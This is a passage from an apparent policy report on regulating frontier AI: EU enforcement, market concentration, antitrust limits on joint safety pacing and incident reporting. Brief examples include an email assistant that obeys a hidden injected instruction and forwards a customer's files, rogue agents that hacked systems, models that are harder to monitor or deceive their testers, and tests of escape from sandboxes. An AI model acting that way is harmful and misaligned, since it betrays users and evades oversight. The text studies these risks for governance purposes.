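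In urgent cases the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings, on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law and that serious damage may follow. This power is most useful before release, when no customers depend on the model yet. It also helps against a company that refuses to let inspectors in. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking a safety rule, so a company with something serious to hide might otherwise choose to refuse.

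### What the EU had enforced by December 2026

In March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including a compulsory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq. It asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about copyright and transparency. It sent separate questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release to developers that the Commission has not named publicly.

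The Commission's information about the summer's break-ins came from the companies responsible. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) quotes an official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. In October the Commission asked them for details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked again in November how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

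Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months into enforcement, neither company had received an order or a fine.

That is too short a time to show that the powers are weak, especially since EU procedure requires several steps before a fine. But the AI Office's work so far gives some idea of how the workload grows. The office could check from outside whether more than 30 companies had published a document and send them similar letters. Establishing what happened inside two companies took repeated rounds of questions. If ten developers had serious incidents in the same summer, the AI Office would probably have to delay some cases.

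### What is harder with few firms

Regulatory capture is more likely when a few firms would receive most of the benefit. Suppose a new safety standard would cost an industry €1 billion and a campaign to defeat it would cost €50 million. With five equal firms, each would save €200 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With fifty, each would save only €20 million and would prefer to let the others pay. Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A trade association can solve this problem for the fifty firms, but it has to collect their money and get them to agree on what to ask for.

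Lobbying clearly influenced SB 53, but the result does not look like the work of the largest developers alone. The bill's sponsors dropped the audits, which benefits the largest developers, but they also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which benefits smaller ones. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust some of the law by regulation. According to Wharton's account, Anthropic praised the bill, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would burden AI companies too heavily.

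Regulators can also come to depend on companies without any lobbying. Only the developers have complete records of how they trained their models, and they employ many of the people who could interpret those records. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. A regulator overseeing several developers can at least compare their answers and ask why one reports far fewer problems than the rest, but it has no such comparison for a monopolist.

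A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a service that millions of people use every day. It can reduce the harm to users by stopping new sign-ups, switching off one dangerous function or making the developer return to an earlier model. These measures are easier to carry out than a full suspension, but they cost the developer less, so they do less to deter the next breach.

Foreign governments can add to regulators' hesitation when the few firms come from one country. Soares recounts that after Brussels announced an €890 million competition fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so a large fine on one of them could become a trade dispute, whereas the same fine on a small European company would get little news coverage.

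#### When everyone relies on the same model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that decisions can get worse overall when all the organisations adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each of them was alone.

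A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two employers each want to hire one of three applicants, two equally good and one poor. Each ranks the applicants, and whoever chooses second takes the highest-ranked applicant who is left. An algorithm never ranks the poor applicant first, but ranks them second 10% of the time. Employers using their own judgement make that mistake 15% of the time. If both employers use the algorithm, they share one ranking and hire its top two, one of whom is poor in 10% of cases. If each uses its own judgement, they have different favourites half of the time and hire both good applicants. The other half of the time they share a favourite, and the second employer hires its next choice, who is poor 15% of the time. One of them therefore hires the poor applicant in 7.5% of cases, even though each employer is less accurate than the algorithm.

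Kleinberg and Raghavan also found conditions under which each firm does best by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the overall result would be better if both used their own judgement. Buyers therefore can't be relied on to keep the market diverse.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, independent errors would exclude an applicant from all three jobs 0.1% of the time. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the figure is 10%. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, but the results for systems built on a shared foundation model were mixed. Companies that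 adapt the same model to different tasks may therefore still make somewhat different errors.

When thousands of businesses share a model, an inspector can find a fault that affects all of them in one investigation and have it corrected with one order. But if the inspector misses the fault, nobody else is likely to find it by noticing that another model gives a different answer. Evaluators also now use AI agents to read through evidence, and agents that run on the model under investigation may overlook its faults.

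### What is harder with many firms

A law can cover small and foreign companies more easily than regulators can enforce it against them. Developers outside the EU have to appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission someone to contact. But a company with no assets or paying customers in Europe can ignore a fine. Blocking its website would stop many casual users but not those who use a virtual private network, which disguises where a person is connecting from.

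A very small firm can also close when an investigation starts, and its founders can offer the same product under another name. Rules that make directors personally responsible would help, but the regulator would still have to find them.

Safety standards are hardest to enforce on open-weight models. Soares mentions a US proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" that would let developers shut down a model in an emergency. That could work for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but neither a kill switch nor a fine on the developer would affect copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

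The EU therefore tries to act earlier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models may be exempt from some basic duties, but not from the additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. Developers of such models have to notify the Commission during development and take steps to make them safe. An order before publication could still prevent a release, whereas a later recall would mostly remove the model from law-abiding websites.

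When a regulator finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, it may have several months to act before an open-weight model catches up. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The regulator could use that time to warn the makers of vulnerable software. It is much less likely to persuade every developer in the world not to publish a model that has caught up.

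### Regulating one firm, a few or many

If one company came to dominate, a government could regulate it like an electricity or water supplier. Vipra and Korinek suggest this for the most advanced models. Under their proposal, regulators would ensure reasonable prices, equal access, disclosure, and high standards of safety and reliability for users. With only one company to inspect, the government could keep inspectors there permanently.

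How such a regulator sets prices would affect safety. If the regulator lets the company charge customers for its safety spending plus a 10% return, the company loses nothing by testing thoroughly, but earns more by choosing a €100 million test over an equally good one for €50 million. If the regulator fixes the price in advance, the company keeps whatever it saves, including by testing less. Either method would need a separate check on safety. The regulator would also have no rival's costs to compare with the company's, and would have to keep up with a product that changes every few months.

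Licensing suits a market with a few large developers. A developer would need approval before training or releasing a model above a certain capability. It would have to show that the model is safe enough, and the regulator would no longer have to prove negligence after something has gone wrong. Losing the licence is also a more serious threat than a fine of 3% of turnover.

The main drawback of licensing is the cost for newcomers. A €20 million review would take 0.05% of the turnover of a €40 billion company but 20% of the turnover of a €100 million company. Companies that already have a licence would gain from making the review harder, so regulatory capture would be a particular danger. Requiring a licence only for developers of systems with dangerous capabilities would limit this problem better than requiring one for every developer.

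When there are hundreds of small providers, regulators may do better to work through the few companies that all of them depend on. A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a developer that has not passed a required test, and an app store can remove a banned product. The EU took a step in this direction on 2 December 2026, when its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta that same day what they were doing about "nudification" apps. These four requests could cover far more apps than the Commission could investigate one by one.

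These controls are weaker against a model that runs on someone's own computer or in a data centre abroad. An app store can judge whether an app's purpose is to undress people in photographs, but a cloud company usually can't tell whether a customer is using a general-purpose model for fraud unless it monitors private data. Google and Microsoft also have a conflict of interest, because they sell cloud capacity to companies whose assistants compete with their own. A rule that lets them cut off unsafe customers should therefore let those customers appeal to someone independent.

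### Auditors who compete for clients

Using private auditors could add inspectors without enlarging the regulator. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

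Competition between auditors could lower prices and encourage better tests, but developers may look for the most lenient auditor, as drivers in New York did with emissions tests. Suppose each of five approved auditors independently has a 70% chance of failing a borderline model. A developer assigned to one of them has a 30% chance of passing. If it can quietly ask all five and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Developers have more reason to shop around if a certificate gives them a defence against lawsuits.

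Registering auditors, as AB 1405 proposed, would help expose those who behave badly, but developers could still choose among the honest ones. Rules could require developers to disclose every auditor they approached, including any they dropped. A public body could also assign the auditors, as researchers did for factories in Gujarat.

The number of developers affects how independent auditors can be. An auditor with fifty equal clients loses 2% of its income if one leaves, but an auditor with five loses 20%. There is therefore a stronger case for paying auditors from a public fund in a concentrated market, even though the regulator has fewer companies to inspect.

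## How competitors can agree on safety within competition law

Regulators can inspect and fine a developer only where a law gives them that power, and much of what US developers do on safety is still voluntary. A common standard therefore depends largely on rivals agreeing to one. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what they can agree to, because an agreement that makes AI safer can also reduce the competitive pressure on the companies that sell it.

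### How a safety agreement can become a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less. Suppose three developers agree to hold back their next models for six months. They gain time for testing, but they also keep their customers without offering a better model, because no rival releases a better one. Customers lose six months of improvements even if the developers' motives are good.

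Small groups find such agreements easier to keep. Suppose an agreement is worth $300 million a month, shared equally among its members. A member that breaks it takes the whole $300 million for one month, after which the others retaliate and the gains end. With three members, the one that cheats makes an extra $200 million, or two months of its usual share. With ten, it makes an extra $270 million, or nine months' share, so cheating is far more tempting. The arithmetic is the same for an agreement to test models thoroughly as for an agreement to raise prices.

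When companies check on each other, it also helps both kinds of agreement. An evaluator inside each company can confirm that nobody has skipped a test. If the other companies see the evaluators' reports, they can also be reassured that no rival is about to release something better.

Competitors can make both lawful and unlawful agreements in the same technical talks. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met for more than five years to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had used the meetings to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had agreed, such as a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck.

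### How US law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, which courts interpret as unreasonable restraints. A court first asks whether the companies agreed on anything. A developer that delays a model on its own does not break section 1, even if it hopes that others will follow. Similar behaviour by several companies does not by itself break section 1 either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. These can include meetings, messages and public statements, and plaintiffs do not need a signed contract.

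If there was an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning the court condemns them without asking about their effects. Holland & Knight puts price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. Good intentions do not make these agreements legal. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by Washington, D.C., lawyers who had refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees, even though they argued that higher pay would improve legal defence.

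Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Holland & Knight think a court could treat a pacing agreement, in which developers jointly slow their work on new capabilities, as a restriction on output. If its sole purpose were to restrict production, it would be illegal per se, and a safety argument would probably not save it. The developers could reply that they are limiting only how quickly their models improve, not how many answers they sell, and that courts reserve per se treatment for practices they know well. They might win that point, but they would then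 have to defend the agreement under the rule of reason, where a 1978 precedent would also count against them.

### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against competitive bidding. Its members could not discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public.

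In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that low bids make buildings less safe, without deciding whether they do. The Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety. A court applying the rule of reason can consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good. The Court said that an industry that believes it needs an exception should ask Congress for one.

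The engineers' argument closely resembles the argument for joint pacing, which is that rivalry pushes developers to neglect safety and so they should agree to compete less. The models of joint pacing described earlier suggest that this may be true, but it would not be a defence even if it were.

The Court did leave room for professional rules that help competition to work. A common test of whether an assistant leaks private data could qualify, because customers could compare the results and choose the safer product. This argument is harder to make for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who are not customers, because preventing it would benefit the public rather than competition. An antitrust court is therefore especially unlikely to accept the strongest reason for developers to cooperate, which is that others would bear most of the harm.

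### Forms of cooperation ranked by legal risk

A legal analysis on Mondaq distinguishes exchanging technical safety information from discussing capabilities, release dates and investment, which are closer to what companies compete on. The table applies that distinction to four kinds of cooperation. Its ratings are judgements, because no court has ruled on any of these agreements among AI developers.

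| Form of cooperation | What each company still decides alone | Main legal danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Its products, prices and release dates | Commercial plans slip into the exchange | Low |
| Common tests | Whether and when to release a model | The test favours the companies that designed it | Low to moderate |
| Common release thresholds | How to meet the threshold | Members can keep a rival's product off the market | Moderate to high |
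| Joint limits on pace | Its prices, and how to use the capacity it is allowed | A court treats the limit as a restriction on output | High |

Sharing a vulnerability carries little antitrust risk because the companies still compete as hard as before. If OpenAI warns Google about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards, each can fix the problem. The purpose of an exchange matters, though. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) mentioned a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the project but said his team monitored this kind of activity. Lists of suspicious accounts look much like ordinary security data, but blocking those accounts also protects the three companies from cheaper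 competitors, so a court would have more to consider.

Shared safety tests carry more risk under competition law when the results show companies how good their rivals' next models are. A shared test for dangerous biology skills is fairly safe legally if an independent laboratory runs it and each company sees only its own results before release. If companies see each other's results as they arrive, a company that learns its rivals' next models are poor may compete less hard.

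Companies that set a common release threshold go beyond measuring models and agree not to sell some of them. Whoever writes the threshold also gains influence over competitors. A developer whose models already refuse nearly all requests about viruses might propose a limit that a smaller rival could not meet for a year. The threshold would be easier to defend if it addressed a proven danger, applied equally to the companies that wrote it, and left each company to make the final decision on release.

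A joint limit on the pace of development is the riskiest kind of agreement because it works by reducing competition. Better models are one of the main things developers compete to offer, and the companies would be agreeing to offer them later.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) set out a three-step plan. First, AI companies would let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

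The second step caused the antitrust dispute. As Holland & Knight describe it, a model that showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own, would have to pass alignment checks before its developer could continue. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thought coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit much like the one a cartel offers its members.

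CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An antitrust waiver is a legal assurance that the government will not treat a stated kind of cooperation as collusion. This waiver would cover conversations, but a binding limit on progress would need much broader protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue under the Sherman Act, but they cannot stop customers and state governments from suing.

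The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google DeepMind all replied favourably that day. OpenAI's Sam Altman later added that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By 15 September, OpenAI had been holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the talks to airlines helping one another on safety.

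Officials were sceptical about an exemption but open to safety work. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, using business slang for building barriers against competitors. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had yet asked for a meeting, and that he was considering updating the government's guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thought existing laws were sufficient.

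Europe's competition chief took a similar line that month. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the view in its headline alongside concern about the need to regulate AI companies. The two are compatible because a regulator can set a minimum standard for everyone while rivals compete to exceed it, and customers can still switch if one product fails.

By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes their request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would allow much more than a narrow waiver for conversations.

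Smaller technology companies objected that a waiver could strengthen the largest ones, as PYMNTS reported. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would protect established developers from newcomers and open models. From the anti-monopoly side, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. These objections don't show that Amodei's fears are insincere, but a slowdown that lets every company keep its place benefits the leader most, so outsiders have good reason to want a say in its terms.

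### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

The case rests on what the companies said in public. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

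They would probably find it hardest to show what the companies agreed to do. Supporting an essay does not commit a company to a limit, and the public replies set no dates, training limits or penalties. The earlier talks that Lehane described show that some of the companies were in contact, but companies can discuss risks without agreeing to slow down. The request for a waiver also supports the defence somewhat, since a company might ask for permission because it has not acted yet.

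The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI paused training in September after a failure by one of its own agents. Anthropic moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Each company could say that it would have done the same without an agreement. The plaintiffs could answer that a delay of at least six weeks, soon after a public call to slow down, is what an agreement would produce.

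US law also generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept this and do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their loss. If a slowdown made each of ten million subscriptions worth $1 less per month, subscribers would lose $120 million in a year and could recover $360 million. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling on their claims.

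### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

Companies can also harm competition by deciding together who gets a product. Project Glasswing is a consortium in which Anthropic's Mythos model searches critical infrastructure for security flaws. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any publicly available model. An analysis in the competition-policy publication ProMarket argued in April that this could break section 1.

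Restricting access makes sense for safety because defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. But a security company outside the consortium has to compete without a tool that its rivals have. The law gives Anthropic wide freedom to choose its customers if it decides alone. The legal risk increases if members help decide whether their own competitors can join.

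In a similar case in 1945, the Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had broken the Sherman Act with rules that let members obstruct applications from local rivals. In a later case about a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops, the Court said that excluding a member is not automatically illegal, but is more suspect when the group controls something that rivals need to compete. Glasswing would be easier to defend if it published criteria for joining, had someone other than a competitor judge applications, and set a date for ending the restriction once the main flaws had been repaired.

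### Legal routes in the United States

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives frontier developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Several routes are available, but none of those open today securely protects a joint limit on the pace of AI development.

#### Asking the agencies

A company can describe a planned agreement in writing to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. In 2014, for example, the department said it would not challenge CyberPoint's platform for sharing data about cyberattacks. Such a letter covers only the conduct described, and does not bind the FTC, state governments or private plaintiffs. The FTC offers advisory opinions with similar limits, and can withdraw them.

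Reviews can take months, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies aimed to answer urgent requests about health and safety projects within seven days. A similar target would suit AI developers, whose models may be out of date before an ordinary review ends.

The agencies can also publish general guidance. In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, they said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output or business plans. Similar guidance for AI could also cover sharing information about ways to defeat safeguards, signs that a model is deceiving its testers, and incident reports. Mondaq notes that the 2014 approach does not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

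In 2015, Congress passed a law that exempts the exchange of certain cyber threat information from antitrust liability. The law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. One of the guidelines' safety zones had covered most collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. In early 2026, the agencies asked for advice on a replacement, and ICLE, a think tank, suggested a 25% limit for research collaborations. The agencies had not published a replacement by July, and none appears in later coverage of the AI dispute.

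A limit of either size would be of little use to the largest developers. According to Momentic's October figures, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 93% of web visits to the seven assistants it tracks. Dozens of small developers could cooperate within such a safety zone, but their agreement would leave out most users and most of the dangerous models. Concentration makes it easier to bring the most important companies together, but competition authorities also scrutinize agreements most closely in concentrated markets.

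#### Joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures in research, testing and production by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the government within 90 days of forming also faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. In the earlier example of the subscribers, notification would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million.

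Developers could use the Act to build a shared laboratory that studies deception in AI models. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would not cover a promise by the laboratory's members to slow their own training.

A standard-setting body offers similar legal advantages. If it is open and balanced and gives objectors a fair hearing, the same Act protects the body but not the companies that take part. Participants can still abuse the process. In 1980, when the association that publishes the US electrical code considered approving plastic tubing for wires, makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable.

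The losing side in that case also claimed to be protecting the public, arguing that plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire. AI developers could make similar claims about open-weight models, and some of them might be true. A committee that includes makers of open models, business customers and independent researchers would be harder for a few large firms to control, but it would also be slower, which matters when a standard may need revising every few months.

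#### Government talks and exemptions

An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if a government official was present when they made it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies prosecuted for fixing prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about their programme, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity. The White House accord carries little antitrust risk as written, because internal controls and outside audits don't restrict what the companies sell. If the companies used its meetings to agree on release dates, the president's support would not protect them.

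Safety talks are less likely to break competition law when the government speaks to each company separately. A federal agency could collect confidential training plans, test the models and publish its own advice, without any company seeing a rival's plans.

One existing law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the members a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But the section is meant to help expand production and supply, so an agreement to slow production would fit it badly.

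Congress could instead exempt AI safety talks from antitrust law. In 1990, it gave the television industry three years to discuss voluntary guidelines on violence without antitrust liability. That exemption covered only that subject and excluded boycotts. An AI exemption could copy those limits and require officials to attend the talks and keep minutes.

Few of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted an antitrust exemption. Most preferred guidance, which antitrust agencies can change more easily as the technology develops. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, said that agencies should not weigh lost competition against unrelated benefits.

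Safety legislation could make an exemption unnecessary. For example, companies that obeyed the 60-to-90-day waiting period in Amodei's plan for legislation would not be making an agreement with each other. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, which section 1 allows. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the company publicly encouraging others to follow. That needs more care, because plaintiffs could try to present a series of matching announcements as an agreement.

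### The European Union's rules

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. A joint limit on AI capabilities therefore fits its wording even more closely than the Sherman Act's.

The article also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. An agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that safer models are a form of technical progress. They would have more trouble showing that consumers gain enough to make up for the delay, and that no milder measure, such as a common test, would work. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions, and they can be fined if they are wrong.

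Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard is unlikely to restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to adopt it, and access is available on fair terms. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors can generally use it only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The exemption also does not cover agreements that stop the partners from doing unrelated research. For new questions, companies can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, though the Commission does not have to give one and the letter does not bind EU courts.

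### Classifying a proposed agreement

Suppose that four frontier developers, which together hold most of the assistant market, draft an agreement with seven clauses. The table classifies each clause under US law, though a court's ruling would depend on the exact wording and on how the companies behaved.

| Clause | Classification | Reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report any new way of defeating safeguards to the other members within 48 hours | Safe | Each company can protect its users and still competes fully | Leave out customer names and product plans, and warn non-members too |
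| 2. Pay jointly for a laboratory that studies deception by AI models | Safe | It adds research without limiting anyone's own work | Notify the government within 90 days |
| 3. Use the same test for whether a model can escape from a sealed environment | Probably safe | Customers can compare results | Publish the method, and let members use stricter tests |
| 4. Tell each other about planned training runs and release dates, so that testers can be ready | Unsafe | Each company learns when it can afford to relax | Give the dates only to an independent testing body |
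| 5. Release no model that fails the escape test | Uncertain | It addresses a real danger but keeps products off the market | Let an open standards body set the threshold and each company decide whether to follow it |
| 6. Wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research | Unsafe | It is a joint limit on development | Each company chooses its own wait, or a law requires one |
| 7. Refuse to sell model access to developers that have not signed | Unsafe | It punishes competitors for staying out | Each company sets its own security conditions for customers |

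A court might accept clause 3 on its own but judge it differently if members used the test results to enforce clause 6. The developers should therefore put the first three clauses in a separate agreement, with an independent body to handle confidential data and a lawyer at every meeting. They could also redraft clause 5 and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on it.

If ten small developers that together held 15% of the market signed the same draft, clause 5 would be less risky, because customers could easily buy from someone else. A small market share would not make clause 6 lawful if a court considered it a plain restriction on output, since per se rules apply to small companies too. However many developers signed, they would do better to propose clause 6 to Congress.

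## Reporting incidents when there are many providers

Competition law leaves AI companies fairly free to warn each other about failures. It is harder to make sure that providers notice failures, report them and learn from each other's reports.

Incident reporting means telling an authority or other firms about a harmful event or near miss that involved an AI system. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

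### What a reporting system has to do

Suppose an assistant that reads email obeys an instruction hidden in a message and forwards a customer's files to a stranger. Its provider needs a definition of an incident to recognize this as one, and a legal duty or some other reason to report it. Someone then has to combine the report with those from other providers and notice, for example, that three assistants have obeyed hidden instructions. The other providers need a warning in time to test their own products, which they would not get from a system that only collects reports and publishes a yearly count.

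### Why reports should go into one file

Suppose a fault causes six incidents, each equally likely to happen at any of six providers. A provider may dismiss one or two incidents as bad luck, so assume it needs to see three to recognise a pattern. If the providers don't share reports, they will all miss the pattern unless one of them has at least three incidents.

The six cases can fall in 6⁶ = 46,656 ways. The table counts the ways in which no provider gets more than two.

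| How the cases fall | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| One at each of the six providers | 720 |
| Two at one provider, one at each of four others | 10,800 |
| Two at each of two providers, one at each of two others | 16,200 |
| Two at each of three providers | 1,800 |
| **Total** | **29,520** |

In the second row, for example, there are six choices for the provider with two cases and five for the provider with none. The cases can then fall in 6!/2! = 360 ways, which gives 6 × 5 × 360 = 10,800.

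All six providers therefore miss the pattern 63% of the time (29,520/46,656), whereas a single file with all six reports always contains enough cases to reveal it.

The same calculation for other numbers of equal providers shows how quickly separate files become useless.

| Providers | Chance that at least one sees three of the six cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 12 | 11% |
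| 50 | 0.8% |

A dominant provider's own records can partly replace a shared file, though that provider would still have to warn the others. If incidents were spread across providers in proportion to October's web visits, of which ChatGPT had 56.6%, OpenAI alone would have a 77% chance of seeing at least three of the six cases.

Grouping reports by underlying model also helps. If fifty assistants ran on four equally popular models and reported every case to the model's developer, at least one developer would see three cases 65% of the time.

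A shared file is useful even when many reports are missing. If each of six cases has only a 50% chance of reaching it, the file will contain at least three of them 66% of the time, which is much better than six complete but separate files. But the reader has to recognise that the cases have the same cause, which is difficult if every provider describes them differently.

### What the laws require

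The European Union, California and New York have all adopted reporting duties. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Event to report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
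| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | In force |
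| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

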